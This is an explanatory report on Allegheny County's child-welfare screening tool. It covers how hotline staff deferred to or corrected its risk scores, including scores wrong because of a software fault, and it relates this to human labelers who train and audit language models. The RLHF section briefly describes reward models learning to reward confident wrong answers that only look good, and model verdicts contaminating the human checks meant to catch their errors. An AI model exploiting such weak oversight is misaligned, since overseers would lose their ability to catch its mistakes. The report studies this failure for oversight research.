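# Child welfare screening overrides and human deference in AI oversight

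## How a hotline call is screened and how human judgments train AI models

Child welfare agencies in the United States take reports of suspected abuse and neglect over hotlines, and their staff decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began showing its hotline staff a risk score before they made that decision. A computer program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces the score. Several research groups have since studied how staff respond to this tool and to similar ones elsewhere.

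AI developers depend on a related kind of judgment. They pay people to read a language model's answer and record whether it is accurate or whether it is better than another answer. Developers use these records, called labels, to train and audit models. Labeling gets harder as models improve, so some researchers now help labelers by showing them a second model's opinion of the answer.

In both settings, a person sees a model's output, and part of their job is to notice when it is wrong. Unlike experiments with hypothetical cases, the hotline provides a record of decisions that trained staff made about real families.

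### One referral through the Allegheny tool

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about two siblings who keep arriving at school unfed. State law sorts such reports, or referrals, into two classes. If a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, an investigation must begin within 24 hours, and hotline staff have no say in the matter. The teacher's report would more likely fall under "general protective services", where staff have discretion. In 2015, 17 percent of reports fell into the class that the county must investigate, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection that includes the developers' own account of the tool. The tool is meant to help staff screen the remaining reports.

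Staff can screen the referral in, which sends the family for investigation, or screen it out, which closes the report without one. Before deciding, they can also order a field screen, a visit to find out whether an investigation is warranted.

The call screener questions the caller and looks up the children, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults in the home. Client View, a program that displays the county's linked records, shows each person's history with child welfare, mental health, drug and alcohol and other services. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports an average of 25 to 35 minutes from answering a call to completing the report for the supervisor, which leaves little time to read a whole household's files. The screener then rates the referral's risk and safety. The screener runs the tool only after making these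 ratings, and so has already committed to a view of the family before seeing a score.

For each child, the tool predicts the probability of foster-care placement within two years if the county screens the referral in, and the probability of another referral within two years if the county screens it out. A placement after an investigation suggests that the investigation was worth making, and another referral after a screen-out suggests that the county may have closed the matter too soon. The developers also considered predicting deaths and near-fatal injuries, but the county had too few to model. They fitted their two models to about 77,000 records from 2010 to 2014, with one record for each child in each referral, and kept 112 of more than 800 candidate variables.

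Next the tool turns each probability into a rank from 1 to 20. Each rank covers 5 percent of the children in the developers' data, so a child with a placement score of 20 is in the top 5 percent for predicted placement. Placement may still be unlikely for that child. In the developers' historical data, about 22 percent of children in the group that the county planned to flag as riskiest were placed within two years.

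The screener sees a single number, the highest score that any child received from either model. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two children. The older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger child scores 7 and 11. The screen shows 15, but not which child or model it came from.

Some referrals are also labeled "mandatory screen-in", based only on the placement scores. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the label appears when at least one child has a placement score of 18 or more. In the example above, the highest placement score is 12, so the label does not appear. If the older child's re-referral score rose to 19, the screen would show 19, but the label still would not appear.

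Even when a referral has the mandatory flag, a supervisor can approve screening it out, and the county documents and reviews each such case. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) assigns every screening decision to supervisors, who weigh the screener's recommendation together with the score and the details of the call, although researchers tend to write as if the screener decides unflagged referrals alone. A recorded decision may therefore reflect two people's judgment. An override is a human decision that goes against the recommendation of the score or model. The clearest overrides are flagged referrals that a supervisor screens out, but it is not always obvious what else would count, because a score such as 11 comes with no particular recommendation.

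The score is not used after the screening decision. Investigators and courts cannot see it, so it does not directly influence an investigator's conclusions about the family. Some referrals, about 10 percent in April 2017, never get a score because the county has no more than basic demographic data on anyone involved.

A software fault during the tool's early years sometimes gave it wrong inputs, so this report distinguishes between two scores. The shown score is the number the worker saw, and the assessed score is the number the same model gives with correct inputs.

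A worker who departs from the assessed score is not necessarily wrong about the child, because the score is only a model's output. At rollout, given a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care and another who did not, the placement model ranked the first child higher about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who evaluated a later version of the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, object that it forecasts the agency's own removals of children and treats them as a sign of harm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that a judge decides on placements and that lawyers represent all parties, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. That reply has some merit, but a placement usually begins with an agency investigation, and the developers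 acknowledged that their data mix a child's underlying risk with the effects of past screening decisions.

The county has changed the tool since 2016. Version 2, introduced in December 2018, dropped the re-referral model. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that a high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute with repeated calls about the same issue, and that the model tended to overrepresent Black children. By April 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household produced a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, and the software defaulted to screening in. A score of 1 to 12 with every child aged 7 or older produced a "low-risk protocol" label and a default of screening out. Supervisors could override both defaults. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes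 the tool as in use.

Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado have adopted similar tools. In these counties, a team discusses the referral and decides whether to screen it in. The score reflects only placement risk, and no referral carries a mandatory flag.

### How a person's judgment trains a model

A language model first learns from large amounts of text. Developers then train it further on human preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In outline, a labeler reads a request and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The developer adjusts the reward model until the answers people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and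 training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In that last step, the reward model replaces the labelers, so no person needs to read the new answers. It learns from the labelers' choices, whether or not they had good grounds for them. If labelers regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the assistant will tend to give confident wrong answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, describes this as the risk of rewarding behavior that only looks good.

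Audits use the same sort of human judgment, but not to train the model. In the Google DeepMind study, raters checked individual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. They could search the web, and they gave each sentence a label such as accurate, inaccurate or unsupported. A developer can count these labels to estimate how often a model gets its facts wrong.

Suppose one of those sentences gives the wrong year for a treaty. The labeler has to read the sentence to judge it, even though its fluent wording may be misleading. The developer may also choose to show another model's verdict on the sentence, such as the word "accurate" with a confidence figure. A further option is to show the material behind that verdict, such as search results, quoted passages or a written argument.

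Verdicts and supporting material usually appear together, but a developer can separate them. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant that produced both, then varied which parts the raters saw. A labeler who sees a quoted passage can compare it with the sentence being checked and reach a different conclusion from the assistant's. Separation works less well for a written argument, which mostly reveals the verdict even when the word "accurate" is hidden.

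In these terms, the Allegheny score is close to a bare verdict. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the tool does not explain its predictions or display the values that went into them. Workers get their evidence from the call and from Client View. The hotline also differs from the labeling task because it involves predicting the future. A careful labeler can look up the treaty's year, but no one can look up whether a child will be in foster care two years from now, so even the best possible judge would make mistakes.

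A label is contaminated when a model's opinion has shifted the labeler's judgment. The contaminated label may well be better than the one the labeler would have given alone, for example if the model's opinion reflects the correct date of a treaty that the labeler does not know. But it is no longer an independent check on the model's opinion. If a developer estimates how often the model errs by asking people who have already seen its verdicts, the estimate will depend partly on those verdicts.

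### Following a model, trusting it and agreeing with it

Automation bias is one of two opposite failures that researchers have named in people who work with automated advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it as following a tool's recommendation despite available information that would show it to be wrong. It produces omission errors, where a person fails to act because the tool gave no warning, and commission errors, where a person acts on a false warning. A screener makes an omission error by closing a serious referral because its score is low, and a commission error by sending investigators to a family because of a mistakenly high score. A labeler can make the same errors by passing a false sentence that the assistant did not flag, or by rejecting a true one that it did.

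Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it would still have helped. Most research on automation bias comes from settings such as cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or students' grades. Hotline screening more closely resembles the tasks in the aversion studies, and fact-checking those in the automation-bias studies, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

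In this report, deference means moving one's judgment towards a model's output because one has seen it, and over-reliance means doing worse with a model's help than without it on the cases where the model is wrong. Deference can be sensible, since moving towards a correct output improves the judgment.

A labeler can rely too much on an assistant even as the labeler's overall accuracy improves. In an invented example, an assistant's verdict is right on 90 of 100 sentences and wrong on 10. Working alone, a labeler judges 69 of the 90 correctly and 6 of the 10, for a total of 75. With the verdicts on the screen, the labeler gets 86 of the 90 and 3 of the 10, for a total of 89. Overall accuracy rises by 14 points, but the catch rate, the share of the model's wrong outputs that the human marks as wrong, falls from 60 percent to 30. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the labels are for.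 It would be a poor one for an audit meant to find the assistant's mistakes.

None of this shows whether the labeler trusts the assistant. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that trust in a tool diverges from adherence to it whenever the tool's target omits something that matters to the decision. A screener may believe that a high score is accurate and still recommend screening out the call, perhaps because investigators visited the family last month. Another may distrust the score and follow the flag anyway, because screening out the call means persuading a supervisor. Similarly, a labeler with a long queue may accept the assistant's verdict without much confidence in it, because checking takes time.

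Agreement with a model is weak evidence of deference, because a person who hadn't seen its output would often have made the same decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues applied the flag's rule to referrals from January 2015 to July 2016, before staff had scores to look at. Staff had screened in 58 percent of the referrals the rule would have flagged, and none of that agreement could have been deference. Disagreement, likewise, is weak evidence against deference, because a supervisor who overrides half of the flagged referrals might have screened out even more without the flag.

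Identifying deference therefore requires knowing what the same people would have decided about the same cases without seeing the model's output. Where the output was wrong, it also requires knowing whether they would have avoided the mistake on their own and whether they still avoided it after seeing the output.

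## What screeners did when the Allegheny scores were wrong

From its launch in August 2016 until February 2019, the Allegheny tool often showed the wrong score because a software fault gave it incorrect information about families. Screeners did not know about the fault, according to Cheng and Chouldechova, but they could still open the databases that held the correct records. Researchers later obtained scores recalculated with the right inputs and compared both versions with staff's decisions. Doing this as an experiment would have been unethical because it would have required deliberately showing hotline staff false scores for real children.

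### How the scores went wrong

The tool looks up a family's records while the screener is still handling the referral. For some inputs, the lookups returned zero when the real value was higher. Suppose a father has two jail bookings and the hotline has taken three earlier reports about his children. If both lookups return zero, the model scores the family as though it had no such history, and the score will usually be too low.

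The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes an error that would produce such zeros, probably the same one, in its list of technical lessons from the project. Programmers had pointed some lookups at tables of finalized data, which fill only later in the process, instead of the temporary tables that hold the information at the time of a call. The original design called for about 1,000 variables, each with its own script, so staff had to correct a mistake separately in every variable that had it. The tool also had no automatic check for abnormal inputs.

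A false zero could also raise a score, because some records lower a family's score. The county says receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families, so these families would look riskier if the lookup missed their benefits.

Some mismatches were unrelated to the fault, because the recalculation took place later, when staff might, for example, have identified a different alleged perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to move the score much.

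De-Arteaga and colleagues published a second paper in 2022 that relies on regression analysis, whereas their 2020 paper mostly compared screen-in rates. It covers 10,946 referrals from the tool's first 17 months. The score shown was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and correct in 22 percent. Most errors were small, and only 10 percent of cases were off by more than 5 points.

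The errors affected the mandatory flag more than the number. Based on the assessed scores, 2,849 of these referrals should have had a flag, but 1,958 (69 percent) appeared without one. The tool also flagged 41 referrals by mistake. The flag could be wrong even when the number was right, because the flag depends only on placement scores. If a child's re-referral score is 20 and a false zero lowers the placement score from 18 to 15, the screen still shows 20, but the flag disappears. In 223 referrals, the number was correct but the flag was missing.

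Screeners did not know about the fault, but they noticed odd scores. In an early survey, nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. The false zeros did not cause all of these scores, since the tool also had early trouble with missing and duplicate identity numbers.

### Whether staff used the tool at all

A screener who ignores every score won't be misled by the wrong ones, so before crediting staff with catching errors, it helps to know whether the tool changed their decisions.

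De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the 10,946 referrals from after the launch with 12,680 from the 19 months before it. They left out referrals where staff had no choice, such as those that the law requires the county to investigate. When the assessed score was high enough for a flag, staff screened in 65 percent of referrals before the launch and 77 percent after it. For all other referrals, the rate fell from 61 percent to 49 percent. These rates can't be compared with those in the 2020 paper, whose sample had an overall screen-in rate of about 45 percent.

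The change does not appear to continue an older trend, because staff had treated each score level much the same in 2015 as in early 2016. It also appears among workers who handled at least 500 referrals in both periods, so staff turnover does not explain it. In a logistic regression that adjusted for the month, the individual worker and the types of allegation, the odds of screening in a referral that should have had a flag roughly tripled relative to the odds for other referrals.

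Investigators' decisions suggest that screeners' choices after the launch were at least as good as those before it. Before the launch, 14 percent of investigations led the county to accept the family for services, and another 11 percent led it to reopen an earlier case. Afterwards, those shares rose to 17 and 16 percent.

Staff screened in referrals that should have had a flag more often than before, even though most of them did not show one. Within this group, the screen-in rate was about the same whether or not the flag appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most of these referrals still showed fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have changed what staff looked for by drawing their attention to families' histories in the county's records. If so, the tool influenced decisions even when a particular score was wrong, and comparing right scores with wrong ones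 would miss that influence.

### Referrals with the same shown score

A corrective override is one made when the model's output was wrong. To look for these, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) grouped 11,802 referrals by the score that staff had seen. If staff had just followed the score, they would have treated referrals with similar displayed scores alike, whether or not those scores were correct.

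Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose assessed score was higher than the shown one, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Staff evidently knew something about the underestimated families that the shown score did not reflect. These decisions are overrides only in a loose sense, because a score of 12, for example, does not correspond to any particular recommendation.

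Investigators, who could not see the score, tended to agree with the screeners. Among referrals that reached them with displayed scores in the same range, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Cheng and Chouldechova found the same pattern in a different sample, 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. Among referrals shown with the same score, staff screened in those scored too low 27 percentage points more often than those scored correctly. Part of that gap was due to other differences, such as more serious allegations. It shrank to 16 points when Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the month and the supervisor, and to 12 points when they also adjusted for the allegations and the people involved.

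Staff screened in overestimated referrals only about 4 percentage points less often than correctly scored referrals with the same shown score. The 2020 paper also shows no clear sign that staff corrected for overestimates, except among the very highest shown scores. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overestimates may be harder to notice, or that staff may worry more about leaving a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. Another possibility is that the overestimates were smaller. Cheng and Chouldechova's regression records the direction of each error but not its size, so it cannot test this explanation.

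The 2020 paper also reports that staff screened in 66 percent of all flagged referrals and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. A lower rate for mistaken flags would be expected if staff caught some of the errors, but false flags were rare. If the sample had about as many as the 2022 sample, which had 41, chance alone could move the 57 percent by about 15 points either way.

### What this comparison leaves open

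De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded, on strong evidence, that staff did not follow the score blindly. The wrong scores could still have done harm, as a simple model shows.

Suppose that a screener forms a view of a family's risk from the call and the records, and puts it on the same scale of 1 to 20. The screener then gives the shown score some weight, w:

final judgment = (1 − w) × own view + w × shown score

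The weight w that a screener gives the score runs from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it). Suppose w is one quarter and two referrals both show a score of 12. If the screener's own view is 16 for the first family and 12 for the second, the final judgments are 15 and 12. The screener is more likely to screen in the first family, so information from outside the score made a difference. But the wrong score still lowered the judgment about that family from 16 to 15.

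Suppose a screener gives weight w to the shown score and 1 − w to their own view. When two referrals show the same score, the screener's judgments of them differ by (1 − w) times the difference between the screener's own views. A gap between underestimated and correctly scored referrals would therefore appear at any weight below 1, so finding one rules out complete copying (w = 1) and little else.

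To measure the score's influence, a researcher needs to compare two families that the screener would have judged alike but whose shown scores differ. If the screener also places a third family at 16, and its shown score is 16, the final judgment is 16 instead of 15. The difference between the two judgments is w, the score's weight, times the difference between the shown scores, so it is zero only if the score has no weight.

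Nobody recorded the screeners' own views on this scale, so researchers have to use a stand-in. The obvious choice is the assessed score, which comes from mostly the same records the screener could read.

### Referrals with the same assessed score

In the 2020 paper's one comparison of this kind, staff screened in about the same share of referrals whose assessed score called for a flag, whatever score they were shown. This held even when the fault had lowered the placement score by more than 12 points. However, staff saw only the highest of the placement and re-referral scores, so the score they saw may have been off by less.

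The 2022 regression applies the same idea to the whole sample. It estimates how each kind of error changed the odds of a screen-in among referrals with the same assessed score. A second regression, limited to referrals that staff had screened in, does the same for the odds that the investigation led to services or a reopened case. The table gives the results as multipliers of the odds. For example, a multiplier of 1.70 raises an even chance of a screen-in to 63 percent.

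| Error in what staff saw | Odds of a screen-in | Odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | × 1.70 | × 2.76 |
| Score too high | × 1.19 | × 1.23 (not significant) |
| Flag missing | × 0.80 | × 1.13 (not significant) |
| Flag shown by mistake | × 2.06 (not significant) | × 0.24 (not significant) |

De-Arteaga and colleagues count a result as significant only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme when there is no real effect, is below 0.01. Most social scientists use 0.05. When a referral has both a wrong score and a wrong flag, its two multipliers combine.

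The underestimated families in the first row probably differed from the others in ways that the assessed score did not capture, since showing staff a lower score is unlikely to have made them keener to investigate. A lookup can wrongly return zero only if the family has something on record, so the fault would tend to lower the scores of families with long histories. The authors also think that these referrals were riskier, and the high rate of services afterwards supports this view.

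This makes the result less reassuring than it first seems. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that the shown score has a weight of one quarter in the screener's final judgment, and that two families have an assessed score of 16. For the first family, the shown score and the screener's own view are both 16, so the final judgment is also 16. The second family has a long and worrying file, so the screener's own view is 20, but false zeros have reduced the shown score to 12, and the final judgment is 18. The low shown score took 2 points off the screener's judgment, but a researcher might conclude that it had no effect, because the family with the lower shown score was still more likely to be investigated.

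De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff avoided omission errors when the score was too low, which seems right for most underestimated referrals. It is unknown whether staff would have screened in even more of them with a correct score or no score. The high rate of services shows that many of these investigations were worthwhile, but it could also mean that staff were screening in only the most obvious cases and missing others. The screened-out referrals would settle the question, but no investigator visited those families.

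The third row of the table is more direct evidence of influence. When a flag was missing, the odds of a screen-in were about a fifth lower than for comparable referrals that kept theirs. At a screen-in rate of 77 percent, that would be a drop of about 4 points. Most referrals with a missing flag also had an underestimated score, and the two multipliers together come to 1.36, so staff still screened in these referrals more often than correctly scored ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasize this second result. But testing whether the flag mattered requires comparing referrals with and without it, and that comparison suggests a small omission effect. The effect is uncertain because a placement score of exactly 18 was the easiest to push below the threshold, so the referrals that lost their flags may have been slightly less serious.

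False flags seem to have had a larger effect, although the evidence is thin because it all rests on 41 referrals. An overestimated score and a false flag together multiplied the odds of a screen-in by about 2.4, compared with similar referrals that had correct scores and no flag. The p-value was 0.02, which misses the study's threshold but would pass the usual one. A plausible reason for the increase is the extra work of getting a supervisor to approve a screen-out. Investigations of wrongly flagged families were also less likely to lead to services or a reopened case, which De-Arteaga and colleagues read as a hint of commission errors.

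This is consistent with the 2020 result that staff screened in wrongly flagged referrals less often than flagged referrals in general. In the model, any weight between 0 and 1 produces both patterns. Staff partly discounted the false flags but were still influenced by them.

Overestimated scores also seem to have swayed staff even when there was no flag. The multiplier in the second row is small, but it was largest for referrals with low assessed scores, where a needless investigation is most likely. In a more flexible model, the chance of a screen-in rose with the size of the overestimate, while the chance that an investigation led to services stayed about the same. Few overestimates were large, so the estimates for those are imprecise.

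### How far the recalculated scores can be trusted

All these comparisons are harder to interpret because the errors were not random. De-Arteaga and colleagues could predict the size of each error from the other information about the referral much better than chance. Cheng and Chouldechova found that scores were more often too low for Black children and more often too high for white children.

In principle, researchers could get around this by applying the fault to referrals from before the launch, finding the families whose scores it would have lowered, and checking how often staff had screened them in without a score. If staff were already screening in these families at unusually high rates, the effect of the wrong score would be the change in those rates after the launch. But neither the county nor the researchers have managed to reproduce the fault, so they cannot run this test.

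Agreement with the assessed score shows that staff made up for the fault, but not that they were right about the child. County analysts found that changes in how agencies classified mental health diagnoses had altered some inputs since the developers built the model. Recalculating a score would not necessarily undo those changes. Some of the "correct" inputs also reflect information that arrived after the call, so in those cases staff may have had no error to catch.

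Most errors were small, so many referrals were a weak test of how screeners respond to wrong scores. A screener who sees 13 instead of 15 has little reason to act differently, and a sensible decision in that case is weak evidence of what the same person would do with a score of 4 that should have been 19. Large errors did occur, but far less often.

Staff may sometimes have made up their minds before looking at the score. In late 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the hotline was short of staff and had more calls than usual. Workers began sorting referrals by apparent seriousness before running the tool, and in some cases a week or two passed before anyone found that a referral in the "not serious" pile had a high score. This overlaps with the period that both glitch analyses cover. If a worker had effectively decided before seeing a wrong score, the data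 would look as though the worker had resisted it. The county does not give the number of such referrals.

### Why staff caught some of the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records was the main reason. When the tool missed three earlier reports, staff could still find them in Client View and had time to read them. It probably also helped that many screeners had formed a view from accurate information before they saw the score. In the county's survey, more than 60 percent of screeners said that they rarely or never searched further after seeing a high score, in many cases because they had already been through the records.

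Another possible reason is that many workers had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch, with 16 junior screeners who had started after it and 49 temporary or occasional ones. On referrals without a flag, an underestimated score was associated with a screen-in rate about 14 points higher among senior screeners, 15 among junior screeners and 14 among the third group. On flagged referrals, the differences between the groups were also too small to distinguish from chance, though there were only 1,494 of these referrals.

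Screeners do not seem to have needed experience from before the tool, at least to notice that a score was too low. That experience may still have helped indirectly, since junior screeners worked alongside senior ones, used the same records and reported to supervisors who could have taught them the older way of working. An office where nobody had ever screened calls without a score might do worse.

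Experience with a particular kind of case may matter more than years on the job. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, studied a similar accident in Maryland courts, where judges receive a recommended sentence but do not have to follow it. About 10 percent of the recommendations contained arithmetic errors, which let the researchers separate the influence of the recommendation from that of the facts of the crime. They found no sign that the recommendations influenced sentences for property crimes, which judges see often. For rarer crimes with more complicated sentencing rules, even incorrect recommendations influenced sentences.

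According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the Maryland results, judges in violent crime cases tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. Hotline staff did roughly the opposite. People do not seem to be generally better at catching errors in one direction, and which errors they catch may depend on which mistake they are more anxious to avoid.

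The screen's design may also have mattered, but it is hard to say how. If the tool had listed the inputs behind its score, a screener might have noticed a zero next to "earlier reports" and remembered seeing three. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it equally possible that screeners would have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

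## Screening records before and after the tool

For most referrals, Allegheny County's hotline staff had no particular reason to doubt the tool's score. Researchers have used the records of these ordinary decisions to see how closely different workers followed the score, and to compare the decisions with those the workers or the tool would have made alone.

### Screeners who never worked without a score

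Staff turnover in child welfare is high, and eventually all the screeners who learned the job before the tool was introduced will have left. If their replacements rely more on the score, the office could slowly lose its ability to correct the tool's mistakes. The same could happen with labelers who have never judged an answer without seeing a model's verdict on it.

Cheng and Chouldechova compared how senior and junior screeners responded to the tool's score, using 28,736 referrals that 76 screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. They compared referrals with similar allegations and people involved, and adjusted for the month and the supervisor. Each extra point of shown score was associated with a rise in the screen-in rate of about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners, who had worked without the tool, and about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners, who had not.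 A senior screener would therefore be about 4 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral with a score of 15 than an otherwise similar one with a score of 10, and a junior screener about 5.5 percentage points more likely.

The difference between the two groups, which the paper describes as significant, is estimated at 0.31 points with a standard error of 0.14. That is significant at the usual 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level that De-Arteaga and colleagues used for the same hotline. The estimate hardly changed as Cheng and Chouldechova added more controls, which counts in its favor.

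Junior screeners also investigated less overall. By the paper's estimates, they were about 10 percentage points less likely than senior screeners to screen in a referral with a score of 1, but only about 4 percentage points less likely with a score of 20. Their decisions followed the score more closely mainly because they closed more of the low-scoring referrals. Omission errors would occur among these referrals if the scores were too low.

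A screener's agreement with the score is weak evidence that they relied on it. Researchers can check how senior screeners decided before they had the tool, but junior screeners made no decisions without it. Supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes give complex cases to experienced staff. If the score captures those cases less well, senior screeners would seem to rely on it less than junior screeners even if both groups trusted it equally.

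The temporary and occasional workers' decisions followed the score about as loosely as the senior screeners' did, and significantly less closely than the junior screeners'. Inexperience alone therefore doesn't explain how closely decisions followed the score. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that the temporary and occasional workers may not have used the tool often enough to come to depend on it.

Junior screeners responded to underestimated scores about as well as senior ones did, but a small increase in reliance on the score would be hard to see in that comparison. In the earlier weighted-average model, raising the score's weight from 25 to 30 percent would still leave 70 percent of the weight on the screener's own view.

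A larger change came after the county fixed the fault in February 2019. Among referrals involving Black or white children, each additional point in the displayed score was associated with an increase in the screen-in rate of 0.6 percentage points before the repair and 1.9 percentage points afterward. Staff may have come to trust the score more once it improved, but a correct score would also agree more often with a screener's own view, even if the screener never looked at it. The county had also introduced a new version of the model a few months before the repair.

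### What the score alone would have done

About 13 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but about half of the referrals involve a Black child. Staff also screen in a larger share of these referrals than of the others. These gaps may partly reflect real differences in need and may partly reflect bias among staff or hotline callers. The tool does not use race as an input, but it uses records that differ between Black and white families, such as earlier reports to the hotline.

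De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions, screening in the referrals with the highest displayed scores until it reached the actual number of investigations. It would have screened in 66 percent of referrals involving Black children and 51 percent of the others. Staff using the tool screened in 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points instead of 15. The gap by neighborhood poverty was also smaller when staff decided. The tool would have screened in 65 percent of referrals from neighborhoods where at least a fifth of families were poor and 54 percent of the rest, while staff screened in 58 and 57 percent.

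Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in a separate study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. (This is not the Cheng who studied seniority.) They compared staff's decisions with a rule that screens in every child whose referral scores 15 or more, the range the tool labels high risk. The rule would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children. Staff actually screened in 62 percent of Black children and 53 percent of white children.

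That April, the county told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis, partly because some of the identity numbers in the researchers' data were wrong. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The rule's gap was now 18 points, and the gap in practice was 7.

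The cut-off of 15 somewhat exaggerates the contrast. In the original data, it produced the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20. In the corrected data, it would also have led to many more investigations than staff opened, and that difference alone can change the size of the gap. But staff's gap was smaller than the rule's at every cut-off the researchers tried, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found the same pattern when they held the number of investigations fixed.

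Overrides can narrow the racial gap without being good decisions, because even random decisions weaken any pattern in the scores, fair or unfair. Suppose staff had followed the tool in 60 percent of referrals and decided the other 40 percent at random, screening in 57 percent of those regardless of race. They would have screened in about 62 percent of referrals involving Black children and 53 percent of other referrals, almost exactly what De-Arteaga and colleagues observed.

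In principle, researchers could use outcomes to tell good overrides from random ones. Cheng and colleagues counted a screen-in as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another referral within two months, and a screen-out as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the rule was right for 51 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the rule was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

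Better data might not settle the question, because the screening decision affects the outcome. Children are more likely to enter foster care if the county investigates. If staff override a high score and close the referral, and the child then stays at home, the case counts against the rule, even though an investigation might have led to a placement.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that staff followed the score more readily for one racial group than for the other. They think the gap shrank because staff used information that was not in the score. That seems likely, given how staff responded to the wrong scores, but the smaller racial gap by itself is weak evidence for it.

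### Whether the tool changed the gap

Someone deciding whether to adopt the tool needs to compare staff decisions made with it to those made without it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions from before and after the launch and found that the tool narrowed the racial gap. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and still work with the county, as the paper discloses.

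The data cover 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 that staff were free to screen in or out. Before the launch, the screen-in rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for referrals involving Black children than for those involving only white children. After the launch, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, a reduction of about 31 percent. Among referrals with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3. The scores in this comparison come from a later version of the model, which the county applied retroactively to referrals from 2013 onwards.

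Most of the change occurred among referrals with scores of 18 to 20. Before the tool, staff screened in high-scoring referrals about 9 percentage points more often if they involved a Black child, and the tool reduced that difference by 6 percentage points.

The tool can narrow the racial gap when staff use it alongside their own judgment, even if following its scores alone would widen the gap. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 referrals about Black children have high scores, and 40 of 100 about white children. If staff screened in only the high-scoring referrals, they would investigate 60 Black families and 40 white ones, a gap of 20 points. Without the tool, staff screen in 30 percent of low-scoring referrals in both groups, but 75 percent of high-scoring Black referrals and only 60 percent of high-scoring white ones. They investigate 57 Black families and 42 white ones, a gap of 15 points.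 With the tool, they screen in 80 percent of high-scoring referrals in both groups and treat the low-scoring ones as before. They now investigate 60 and 50, a gap of 10 points. The tool made staff more consistent about high-scoring referrals, and they still used their own judgment on the rest.

So the score could have made staff decisions less unequal even though those decisions were less unequal than the score itself. But the studies disagree about how much the gap changed after the launch. The table gives screen-in rates in percent, first for Black children and then for the comparison group, with the gap in parentheses.

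| Study | Before the tool | With the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 68 and 59 (9) | 62 and 53 (9) | 66 and 51 (15) |
| Cheng and colleagues, original data | 52.5 and 41.2 (11.3) | 61.8 and 52.8 (9.0) | 71.0 and 51.0 (20.0) |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 50.5 and 42.7 (7.8) | 50.2 and 43.1 (7.1) | 67.9 and 50.0 (17.9) |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | (10.9) | (7.6) | not estimated |

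The rates are not directly comparable between rows because the studies excluded different referrals, and the middle two rows count children instead of referrals. Still, each study that estimated the score's own gap found it much larger than the gap in practice. The change from before the tool to after it ranges from zero to 3.3 points.

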